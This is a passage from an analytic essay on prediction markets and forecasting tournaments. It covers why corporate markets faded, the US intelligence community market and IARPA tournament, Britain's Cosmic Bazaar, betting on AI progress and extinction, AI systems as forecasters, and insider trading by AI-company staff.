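The theory also fails to explain why some markets ended even though they threatened nobody. Google's executives joked about Prophit's harsh forecast of a late hire and then acted on it, but the market still faded. Berg warned that a controversial market might not be repeated, but an uncontroversial one "may fizzle" for lack of interest.

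### The cost of running a market

Michael Story, a forecaster who worked on the Good Judgment Project, a large study of forecasting skill, thinks his colleagues blame office politics because that explanation flatters them. In *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, he says he often meets leaders who are keen to start a market and nearly always advises them not to. He puts the cost at six figures or more, for software, prizes, a project leader and a lot of time spent writing questions.

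Adam Siegel, co-founder of Inkling, gave a lower estimate in The Journal of Prediction Markets. He thought a market needed one or two people for 8 to 12 hours a week in its first three months, and 2 to 4 hours a week after that. That is about 180 to 620 hours in the first year, or $18,000 to $62,000 at $100 an hour. Siegel was selling market software, and Story's organisation offers forecasts by a panel of experts, so each had a reason to favour his figure.

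Neither estimate includes the traders' time. Yagudin and colleagues guess that Google's traders spent working time worth $1.5 million on Prophit, or about $1,000 each, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. The true cost may have been low if employees traded during time they would otherwise have wasted.

Good questions are probably harder to supply than money. Traders like questions with a clear answer and a date, such as whether North Korea will test a missile of a certain range by October. Story points out that a leader wants to know how worried to be about North Korea, which the missile question only partly answers. Siegel found that new clients often asked questions no event could settle, such as whether the company should invest in a technology. Berg had trouble with questions about outside events, because employees often knew little about the events that mattered most to the business.

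If this explanation is right, markets should fade when the people writing the questions leave or lose interest, whatever the prices show. That fits Prophit and HP's markets, which depended on a few enthusiasts. It does not explain why Microsoft stopped a market early, when the organisers had already done most of the work. It also does not explain the lubricant maker's decision, unless the head of sales had considered what it took to run the market. Taylor reports only that he ignored the evidence.

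### Gains too small to notice

HP's Kay-Yut Chen gave a simpler reason for the end of the company's first markets. They were usually only a few percentage points more accurate than other methods, which Chen told King (2006), in *Workers, Place Your Bets*, "was not high enough to be adopted". A company has to train people and change its routines to use a new method, so a small improvement may not justify the effort.

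Managers may also be unable to detect a worthwhile improvement. Ford's sales market cut the typical error by 14%, but even with 78 forecasts the researchers could not rule out luck. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to randomly choose which of Google's quarterly goals would have a market, to test whether markets improved results as well as forecasts. They gave up after calculating that Google had too few suitable goals for the test to detect any plausible effect. Managers had little chance of noticing a benefit that researchers with full access to one of the largest company markets could not measure.

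This is a good explanation for HP and perhaps for Ford, though Ford's reasons are not public. But it implies that companies would keep markets with large, obvious gains, and Microsoft's schedule markets are the clearest evidence against that. Berg said that existing schedule forecasts were usually inaccurate and the markets were very accurate, so the gain should have been noticeable.

### Gambling and securities law

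Companies can avoid most gambling law by using play money, but insider-trading law is harder to avoid. The law professor Tom Bell explains in The Journal of Prediction Markets that Varian's problem, employees trading their company's stock on what a market price reveals, arises whether the market uses cash or points. Bell suggests publishing important information or setting up safeguards against such trades, but publishing the information would also give it to competitors.

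Hanson argued in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (2007) that insider trading rules may discourage companies from trying prediction markets at all. The rules also limit what companies ask in their markets. Google ran no markets on its advertising revenue, the figure that mattered most to its share price.

The law better explains why companies leave some questions off their markets than why they close the markets. A company that has opened a market has presumably accepted the legal risk, and no change in the law accounts for the closures at HP, Google or Microsoft. The law may have contributed to the four closures that followed bad news, because a forecast that a major project will fail could be inside information. The company would then have to restrict its employees' share trading or warn its shareholders early.

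### A record that favours successes

Published studies may make company markets look better than most of them were. Cowgill and Zitzewitz chose three companies partly because their markets were among the largest the researchers knew of, and large markets tend to forecast better. Cowgill also helped to found one of the three markets. The reports of Crowdcast's successes come from people trying to sell its software. Siegel checked more than 7,000 Inkling markets and found that final prices were close to the true probabilities. However, those markets came from Inkling's whole platform, and the company stood to gain from a good result.

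If weaker markets went unreported, some companies probably dropped theirs because the forecasts were poor. Siegel says companies often contacted Inkling wanting to run a pilot among five to seven friends, which is too few people to produce a reliable price. A manager who judged the idea by such a trial would have had good reason to stop.

Publication bias explains part of the puzzle, but not the best-documented cases. At Microsoft, for example, the organisers reported in the same talk that their schedule markets were accurate and that the markets had not spread.

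### Better software

Yagudin and colleagues point out that markets now compete with much better forecasting tools than they did in the 2000s. Companies can buy software that predicts sales, staff departures and project dates from past data, and each further forecast costs almost nothing. One seller of sales software, People.ai, was valued at $1.1 billion by 2021. Nuño Sempere, a coauthor, takes this as evidence against Hanson's theory. He reasons that companies happily buy forecasts that may embarrass their managers, so they probably rejected markets because of their cost and limited usefulness. But a manager does not learn from a sales model that the staff privately expect the project to fail, so software may be less threatening than a market even when both produce the same forecast.

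A story from Microsoft (2016) supports the idea that better methods made some forecasts unnecessary. An employee had charted the errors in project schedules since the development of Windows 95 and found that each management team was wrong by its own consistent margin. The employee stopped in the late 2000s because schedules had become so accurate that the exercise was no longer interesting.

The early closures came too soon for software to be the main reason. HP ended its first markets in 1999, and Microsoft's groups had declined to adopt theirs by 2007. Software may better explain why companies have been slow to return to markets for routine questions such as monthly sales. It is less useful for questions with no history, such as whether a company will finish an unusual new product on time.

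### Why Koch's market lasted longer

Koch was still running its markets in September 2013, more than five years after it started, although Hanson's comment suggests that they had ended by late 2015. It asked 1,345 questions in under five years, about 23 a month, and almost all were about outside events, such as unemployment, elections and the price of spandex in China. Many could be settled from published figures, which must have made them easier to write than questions about a company's own projects. Traders were not judging their colleagues, and as a private company Koch faced less risk from insider-trading law.

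The senior manager who set up the markets wanted forecasts, but he also wanted his colleagues to think in probabilities and face their mistakes. He thought they were overconfident and tended to say that a thing would or would not happen. Koch offered no prizes but publicised the most successful traders. Its 57 participants averaged 220 trades each, compared with 10 at Ford. This training could be useful even if nobody used a particular forecast to make a decision.

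Koch's experience fits several explanations, so we can't tell from it which of these features kept the market going. Accuracy probably wasn't the main one, because Koch's market improved on its experts' forecasts by less than the other two companies' markets did. Google has since returned to internal markets with Gleangen, which has apparently also lasted for years without becoming important to senior managers.

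## Forecasting markets inside intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market in 2010, seven years after the Pentagon cancelled its own. They put it on their classified network, where the public could not see it or trade on it. It ran for about ten years, longer than the markets at Hewlett-Packard, Google or Koch, and had almost no effect on what the agencies wrote.

Some researchers on the 2003 programme had wanted a closed market from the start. In Nextgov's *Is there a future for futures trading?* (2004), Forrest Nelson, a founder of the Iowa exchange, described his group's plan to have a few traders from the CIA, the FBI and perhaps Israeli intelligence bet secretly on terrorist attacks. Looney proposed a closed market the same year. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, says the 2010 version closely approximated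 Looney's idea.

### The Intelligence Community Prediction Market

The office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US agencies, set up the market with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' rough equivalent of DARPA. Staff traded in points, because cash might have created conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) estimates that 4,300 people made 190,000 forecasts. Only several hundred of the 4,300 took part regularly, but the total is about three times the number of people who ever traded on Google's Prophit.

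IARPA develops methods and expects another agency to take over the ones that work. The National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies, agreed to run the market and then handed it back. IARPA's leaders decided that operating a finished system was not a research agency's job, and its funding ran out in 2020. One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that analysts had cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports in total.

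### Scoring a paragraph against a price

Intelligence reports usually express uncertainty in words, which makes it hard to compare them with a market. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found a way to do it, in a study that IARPA paid for:

1. They chose 41 well-regarded reports from 2012 to 2014 and turned statements in them into 99 questions.
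2. The market's administrators posted the questions for staff to trade on.
3. Five experienced analysts, who had not written the reports, read them and gave the probability that each report implied. Between one and four of them answered each question.
4. The researchers compared each answer with the market's price on the same day.

They illustrate the method with an invented report because the real ones are secret. It states with "moderate confidence" that a country will be more at risk of widespread violence. The matching question is whether two groups will clash before 1 January 2014, killing at least 100 people within a week.

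The reports' implied probabilities missed the outcome by 41.6 percentage points on average, and the market's prices missed by 30.2. The market had newer information, because each question was posted at least 13 days after its report came out. If that explained the market's lead, the lead would be expected to grow with the delay, but it was 17 points on the questions posted soonest and under 2 points on those posted after more than 50 days. When the readers adjusted the reports' forecasts for recent events, the average miss fell to only 39.4 points.

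The weak step is the third one, in which readers turned the reports' prose into probabilities. Two or more readers answered 83 of the questions, and on 22 of those their answers differed by 50 points or more. Mandel reanalysed the data and found that readers who thought an event likely also tended to read the report as calling it likely. The readers had given their own forecasts before opening each report, and these had an average Brier score of 0.194, about the same as the market's 0.188. After reading the reports they scored 0.150, better than the market, though the difference could be luck. So a handful of analysts working alone did as well as a market with thousands of members, and some of the reports' apparent inaccuracy probably came from the difficulty of turning prose into numbers.

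The market's record was not impressive either. The study's calibration figures imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Answering 0% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.18, roughly the same as the market's. Traders gave 15 events a probability between 60% and 80%, and four of them happened. A forecaster who always says "no" is useless for warning, but these results suggest that traders were too ready to believe in the dramatic events that reports discussed.

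### The IARPA tournament

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA also paid outside researchers to compete at forecasting world events. Five programmes recruited forecasters and looked for the best way to combine their estimates. The intelligence agencies chose the questions, which ranged from the price of oil to clashes in the East China Sea. IARPA graded the answers every day using the Brier score.

The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best method did 40% better than the other teams and 60% better than a simple average of forecasts from its own untrained volunteers working alone. Mellers and Tetlock were describing their own victory, but they had not chosen the questions or the scoring rule.

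Recruiting better forecasters, training them to avoid common biases, and having them work in teams or markets each added roughly 10%. Better formulas for combining the answers added 35%. One part of the formula pushes the average p away from 50%:

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

An average forecast of 70% becomes 84%. The reasoning is that each person knows only some of the evidence and so forecasts cautiously, while the group knows more and can justify a more confident forecast. The project also put the top 2% of its forecasters, called superforecasters, into elite teams. Their accuracy did not fall back towards the average the next year, as it would have if they had merely been lucky.

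Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat the intelligence community's by about 30%. Many people have overstated this result, taking it to mean that gifted amateurs are better than professional analysts, which the post *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls a misconception. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. The professionals' forecasts came from the classified market, so the formula for combining forecasts may explain much of the gap.

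One of the five programmes grew directly out of the Policy Analysis Market. George Mason University, where Hanson teaches, entered a combinatorial market, DAGGRE, and then ran another, SciCast, on science and technology until 2015. As in the Policy Analysis Market, traders could bet on the chance of one event if another happened. Such markets produce an enormous number of combinations, so the software stored only the links between related questions and treated other questions as independent.

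### Markets against scored polls

The tournament also provided the best test so far of whether forecasting needs a market. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment in which more than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. The researchers randomly assigned some people to trade in a market and others to state probabilities, alone or in teams, and ranked the second group by Brier score. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But teams' probabilities were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for known errors. The teams' advantage was largest early in long questions, when a warning is most useful.

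The comparison by Dana and colleagues, in which traders stated a probability before each trade, covered 535 volunteers and 113 questions from the third season. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the market's Brier score was 0.114. A simple average of the stated probabilities scored 0.14, and the full formula scored 0.105. The formula's lead over the market could be due to luck, but an average of the two beat the market by more than luck could easily explain.

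An agency that tracks its forecasters' accuracy can do without a prediction market. The case for a market is stronger at the beginning, when nobody has a track record, because prices give more weight to confident people without relying on past results. Even then, a poll is easier for busy staff to use and looks less like gambling.

### Cosmic Bazaar and INFER

In April 2020 the British government launched a similar project, Cosmic Bazaar, a forecasting website for civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) mentions questions on Covid infection rates, Arctic sea ice and a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the site's first year, 1,300 people from 41 departments and elsewhere made more than 10,000 forecasts, about eight each. The article called America's experience "a cautionary tale" because by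 then no US intelligence agency had an active tournament. Other European governments were trying the idea, and the Czech Republic was running public tournaments with several of its agencies.

The main American platform by that time was outside the agencies and open to the public. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started it in 2020 as Foretell. It later moved to the University of Maryland under the name INFER, and the research institute RAND has since taken it over as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In February 2023 INFER and Cosmic Bazaar, which had grown to 2,000 forecasters, agreed to put identical questions to both crowds. INFER (2023) called them the largest forecasting efforts then supporting the two governments. The joint questions covered biofuels, artificial intelligence and the future of the internet, and closed at the start of 2024. The exercise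 was small, and INFER's leading forecasters answered no more than six questions each.

There is little public evidence of how active Cosmic Bazaar or RAND's platform is in late 2026. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office advertised for a company to supply and manage crowd forecasting software for "high priority questions" (Cabinet Office, 2024). The British government still wanted such forecasts then, but the notice was an early enquiry to suppliers and doesn't show that a contract followed.

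### Why nobody protested

These projects covered war and mass killing, as the Pentagon's market would have, yet none seems to have provoked a row in Congress or Parliament. Secrecy helped the classified market, since senators could not read its questions aloud at a press conference. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because IARPA's federally funded tournament was public and some of its volunteers traded in markets on geopolitical events.

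The lack of cash bets was probably more important. Volunteers in the market that Dana and colleagues studied received a $250 gift card if they traded on at least 25 questions, however well they did. Nobody could lose money or collect a payment because a particular attack succeeded. IARPA later offered $250,000 in prizes for good forecasting in a public contest, IARPA's *Geopolitical Forecasting [GF] Challenge 2*. But those prizes were more like research grants than winning bets, because they rewarded methods that did well on a long list of questions.

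The sponsors also chose milder names. DARPA had called its programme Futures Markets Applied to Prediction, while IARPA called its tournament Aggregative Contingent Estimation, which senators were less likely to denounce. Because the sponsors dropped the cash and the financial language together, we can't tell how much each change helped. They were also luckier in their timing, since none of these projects belonged to an office that was already fighting Congress over surveillance.

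### Why analysts ignored the forecasts

Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 current and former officials in 2021 and 2022 to find out why the forecasts had so little influence. Most answers included more than one obstacle.

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees | What they described |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic incentives | 60% | No office had the job of using the forecasts, and analysts feared a record of their mistakes |
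| Lack of interest | 56% | Senior officials did not see how to act on a probability |
| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | One analyst thought the forecasters were bored staff without a real job |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Analysts had no time for another system |
| Unfamiliar method | 8% | People discount results when they can't follow how someone reached them |

The sample leans towards supporters of forecasting, because the interviewers mostly approached people they knew through such projects and had published with the Good Judgment Project's leaders. The answers are opinions about what went wrong, and nobody tested whether removing an obstacle would have helped. Still, supporters had little reason to say demand was lacking if it wasn't.

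The first obstacle in the table resembles the explanation that company managers protect their authority. Koch's traders could forecast elections and unemployment without threatening anyone, because such forecasting was not the main work of Koch's managers. But in an intelligence agency, judging foreign events is the staff's own work. A market price on a coup competes with the country expert's judgment, and it gives a junior trader as much say as a senior one. Schwarz's lesson from Google, to ask about outside events, would therefore not have made the market less threatening here.

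Many interviewees thought one powerful supporter could overcome these obstacles. One argued that putting some crowd forecasts in the president's daily intelligence briefing would encourage offices that wanted similar influence to use them. The market's history gives this view some support, because it had users, money and a sponsor for ten years, but no senior reader ever asked for its prices. But a supporter can leave, as the founders of Google's Prophit did. Another interviewee thought only a legal requirement would last.

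### Explanation or a number

Some critics think the forecasts failed because they didn't meet officials' needs. One interviewee argued that few important decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. Another said the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". A third reported that officials struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. Schwarz makes a similar point in Asterisk about Metaculus, a public forecasting site where he used to work. Its forecasts have been well calibrated for more than ten years but have had little effect on institutions, and he thinks people also want narratives, history and the chance to ask questions.

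The table understates how common this complaint is. The 8% figure for an unfamiliar method comes mainly from a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent. When asked what should accompany a forecast in a report, most interviewees wanted to know how the method worked or who the forecasters were, and some wanted the evidence. Samotin and colleagues also counted the complaint about missing reasoning as a lack of interest.

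Stastny and Lehner found some evidence that explanations help people forecast. In 37 cases, a reader moved their own estimate away from a report's conclusion after reading it, and in 32 of those cases the new estimate was more accurate. These readers had apparently learned something from the analysis that its authors had missed, and that they could not have learned from a price alone.

But forecasts of 20% and 40% often justify different decisions. Suppose that evacuating an embassy costs $10 million and would avoid $30 million of harm if a mob attacked it. Evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above one in three, so officials should evacuate at 40% but not at 20%. Officials can also misunderstand each other when explanations contain no numbers. If experienced analysts can read the same report and come away with probabilities 50 percentage points apart, two ministers can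 do the same without noticing.

The critics are right that a price without an explanation is not enough, but that is no reason to rely on prose alone. Traders on the classified market could exchange reasons, but nobody had the job of summarising them for officials. This failure, too, was partly due to the lack of an office responsible for the forecasts. Perry World House (2022), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, therefore recommended that a new American platform use polls instead of a market, give readers context with each forecast, and belong to the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

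Sixty per cent of the interviewees would go further and require analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would comply only as a formality. That is a real risk, but analysts would find it harder to ignore forecasts they had to respond to than ones they had to look up, and their responses would supply the reasoning that officials say is missing.

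## Public betting and forecasting on AI

The public can now bet money on which company will have the best AI model next week. On sites that don't use cash, people can also forecast whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Nobody will be able to check a forecast of human extinction the way intelligence agencies could check a forecast of war, by waiting to see whether it happened.

### What people can bet on

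Dan Schwarz, writing in Asterisk, counted a few dozen AI markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, mostly about which lab would have the top model on a given date. Trading in them totaled about $25 million, less than 1% of the $3.8 billion he counted in markets on risks such as wars and epidemics.

Schwarz thinks many people would want good forecasts about AI, but he doubts that these markets help anyone choose a model, a supplier or a regulation. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" contracts cover too short a period to guide a decision. Kalshi settles them with rankings from Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers. AI experts don't consider these rankings a credible measure, and a company buying a model for its accountants needs to know how well it does accounting rather than how popular it is.

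Some contracts cover more useful questions. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled its Fable 5 model after the US government placed export restrictions on the company. Kalshi reported that its traders saw a 57% chance that access would return before 1 July, 67% before 10 July and 75% before 17 July. Companies that relied on the model could have used those prices to decide whether to switch to another. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Traders had given only a 10% chance to a return between 1 and 9 July, the difference between the first two prices.

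Questions about catastrophe are mostly on sites without cash bets. Metaculus, which scores forecasts without trading, has posted questions on whether a disaster will kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100 and whether AI would be the cause. Manifold users have opened markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by a given year.

Even questions about ordinary progress are hard to word. *AI and Its Consequences*, a set of predictions that draws on Manifold questions, asks whether AIs will "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. AI systems were by then about as good as professional forecasters, so the answer depends on who counts as trained.

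### Why nobody can price extinction

If an exchange offered a contract on whether AI will wipe out humanity within ten years, nobody could ever collect on a "yes" bet, because it loses if humanity survives and its holders are dead if humanity doesn't. However great the danger, "yes" would be worth something only to a person who hopes to resell it to a more frightened buyer.

A "No" contract pays $1 after ten years if humanity survives. In a savings account at 4% interest, 68 cents also grows to $1 in ten years, and the account is equally useless if everyone dies. The contract is therefore worth 68 cents whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 50%. At 8% interest, it would be worth 46 cents.

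The market price could still look like a warning. When "yes" trades at 20 cents, "no" costs 80, and a sceptic won't pay 80 cents for something worth 68. "Yes" could therefore stay anywhere up to 32 cents, and a newspaper might report a 32% chance of extinction that no trader believed in. If the exchange paid 4% interest on open positions, sceptics would buy "no" until "yes" fell almost to zero, and that price wouldn't measure the danger either.

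Interest rates might weakly reflect expectations of an AI catastrophe, because people who expected to die soon would spend their savings, which would raise rates. But government borrowing and fast economic growth, including growth from AI that works well, can also raise rates.

Removing the money doesn't help, because forecasters get a score only if humanity survives. If it does, someone who honestly forecast a 30% chance of extinction gets a Brier score of 0.09, while someone who said 0% gets a perfect score of 0. In reciprocal scoring, one proposed remedy, two groups forecast separately and each earns rewards for predicting the other's answer. This gives people a reason to think carefully, but it can't detect a mistake that both groups share.

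### Smaller disasters, warning signs and loans

A market can pay out on a disaster that leaves most people alive, but its price reflects only the risk of disasters that people survive. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and a 1% chance that it kills between a tenth and half of humanity. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills at least a tenth of humanity would be worth about 1 cent, ignoring interest, because its buyers could collect only in the second case.

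US law may soon rule out many such contracts. The Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act in November 2026, but the House has not. The table applies the bill to some possible AI contracts. The last column is one reading of the bill's terms, which no court has interpreted.

| Contract | Could a winner collect? | Under the Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| A named laboratory has the top model on a given date | Yes | Allowed |
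| A model passes a test of whether it can help make a biological weapon | Yes, if someone publishes the result | Probably allowed |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack causes $1 billion of damage | Yes | Probably allowed, unless it counts as terrorism or war |
| An AI accident kills at least 1,000 people | Yes | Barred |
| Terrorists kill people with a weapon that AI helped to design | Yes | Barred |
| AI causes human extinction | No | Barred |

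The CFTC could still review the cyberattack contract under its own new rule, which covers unlawful activity. The bill applies only to registered exchanges, so it wouldn't affect forecasts on Metaculus. Banning the extinction contract would remove no useful information, since its price is meaningless. Banning contracts on AI accidents could remove some, though existing markets on rare events give little reason to expect accurate prices.

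Markets can still forecast warning signs, such as a model passing a dangerous-capability test. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) describes how Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology combines several overlapping questions into an index. No single question captures whether AI is becoming dangerous, but several imperfect ones together might come closer. The article warns that this costs more, that forecasters may find near-identical questions dull, and that some concepts still can't be defined. Somebody must also judge how much each warning sign raises the risk of catastrophe, and no market can check that judgement.

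People who disagree about extinction can also bet through a loan. In 2017 Bryan Caplan, the economist who defended terrorism markets against Viscusi, paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. This solves the problem of payment because the pessimist gets his money while he can still spend it.

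Caplan's terms amount to interest of about 5.5% a year above inflation, but this doesn't show how likely either side thinks the end of the world is. An ordinary bank would also lose its money if the world ended, so a pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no financial reason to accept Caplan's terms. The rate also depends partly on the borrower's credit and on how much each side enjoys making a point. The lender has to trust the pessimist to repay. He could ask for collateral, but that would lock up money the pessimist wants to spend before the end.

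### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of AI's capabilities can still be scored, because those capabilities develop quickly. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Several came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Todd sat on the panel and was more optimistic about AI progress than most of its members.

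| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take people | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
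| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solving an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who expected what these leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

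Todd made two mistakes that other forecasters may have shared. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected test scores to rise by a steady number of points, but a rise from 2% to 4% was as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

Most of the six misses in the table depend on whether the fast trend continued, so they are not independent. But most forecasters expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, and Todd agrees that the effect has been small. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines another survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. That survey's forecasts were close on most of the tests but about 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking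 skill and is the most relevant of them to dangerous capabilities.

Newer methods have not made forecasts about AI reliable. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI solved one within months. Schwarz told Collier that even the best forecasts about AI's future are not much better than chance, whereas forecasts about the wider economy are close to perfect.

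These errors matter when the same people estimate the danger. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament on existential risk that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In the tournament's published results, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Superforecasters have the better record on elections and wars, but that is a poor reason to prefer their lower number, because experts have done better on AI. The experts' better record at predicting AI test scores doesn't prove that their 3% is right either, since a powerful AI system is not necessarily dangerous.

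### AI systems as forecasters

In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also forecast when AI would beat the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the superforecasters expected this in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2033. Five months later, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had likely matched the superforecasters, though none had clearly surpassed them.

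ForecastBench takes its questions from data series, such as share prices, and from forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Metaculus. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were modestly ahead of language models in an earlier round. By July 2026 a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the questions from forecasting sites. The institute warned that its human forecasts dated from 2024, so it had to estimate statistically how those people would have done on newer questions.

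Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans in 2024 mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally work in teams and update often. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but its own research supports the value of teams.

Copying is also a problem. AI systems can see the current price on questions from forecasting sites, and an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the price they were shown, and that none clearly beat it. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a little-known group, reaches a similar conclusion and finds no improvement as models grew larger. An AI forecast may therefore add little to the price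 where an active market exists, but most questions about AI disasters have no such market to copy.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more recent comparison by Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that luck could easily explain. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the 2026 comparison, a team of all 274 bots did worse than the top ten, losing by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

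In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) thinks AI is now close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he wrote that it couldn't compete with them. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company. He shows that on 20 August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and machines. About a month earlier, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning.

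People disagree about whether AI will get much better at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, also by Alexander, cites the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that the outcomes depend too much on chance and that good human forecasters are already near the limit. Alexander expects an answer in the next year or two.

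### Schwarz's case against markets

Schwarz argues that AI is making prediction markets less useful for forecasting. A chatbot can discuss a question too vague for an exchange to settle, explain its reasoning and suggest what to do next. It needs no traders, so it avoids the problems of thin markets and insider trading. His company, FutureSearch, gains if people agree, but the low cost of AI forecasts supports his argument. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, it took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7%. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. The three forecasts are close, though nobody will know until 2040 whether they are right.

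AI systems are also already trading on prediction markets. The founder of Preseen told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. That can be true even if no system on ForecastBench clearly beats market prices, because a trader can bet only on the least accurate prices. The founder added that most of the easy money was gone and that similar AIs were now competing for what was left.

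The important questions in AI risk are often about policy, such as whether a new safety law would make an accident less likely. A market can pay only on what happens, so it can't settle what would have happened without the law. Alexander thinks an AI might answer such questions by working through many combinations of circumstances. But AI systems did much worse on "if this, then what" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. To test whether AI can judge causes, the institute's researchers are now using a computer strategy game that they can replay with one decision changed.

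Alexander also gives an example of how easily people can ignore these forecasts. He asked two AI systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, enforced by monitoring data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. His own movement is spending heavily to bring about such a treaty, and he decided the question was probably outside what the systems do well. He may be right, but managers have dismissed unwelcome market prices just as easily.

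### What a model doesn't know

Collier asked Schwarz about the main objection, that a market gathers information from many people and an AI doesn't. Schwarz replied that a model gathers information too, by learning from a vast number of articles and combining what they report. This is a good answer for public facts, but it does not cover a release date that exists only in a company's internal calendar or a test result that only a few engineers have seen. A market can pay people to reveal such private information.

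Much of what insiders' trades would reveal is confidential, and they aren't allowed to trade on it. Schwarz himself notes that the right insiders probably have "decisively better information" on most short-term questions, and that many markets only make private information public. A company's staff can therefore easily win money from outsiders on a contract about its model release next week. They have less of an advantage on a contract about an AI accident in five years, because much of what will decide the outcome hasn't happened yet.

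### Trading by AI company staff

OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets, according to a February 2026 Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Fidji Simo, a senior executive, told staff that the employee had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". OpenAI confirmed that its policies forbid staff to use such information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, but it hasn't named the employee or described the trades. The report also mentions 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, which suggests that this employee was not alone, although suspicious trades may just be lucky.

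According to Semafor, OpenAI had changed its policy to mention prediction markets shortly before it dismissed the employee. Few of the more than 100 companies, banks, law firms and others that Semafor contacted had explicit rules. Apple had restricted trading by its staff, according to *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (AppleInsider, November 2026).

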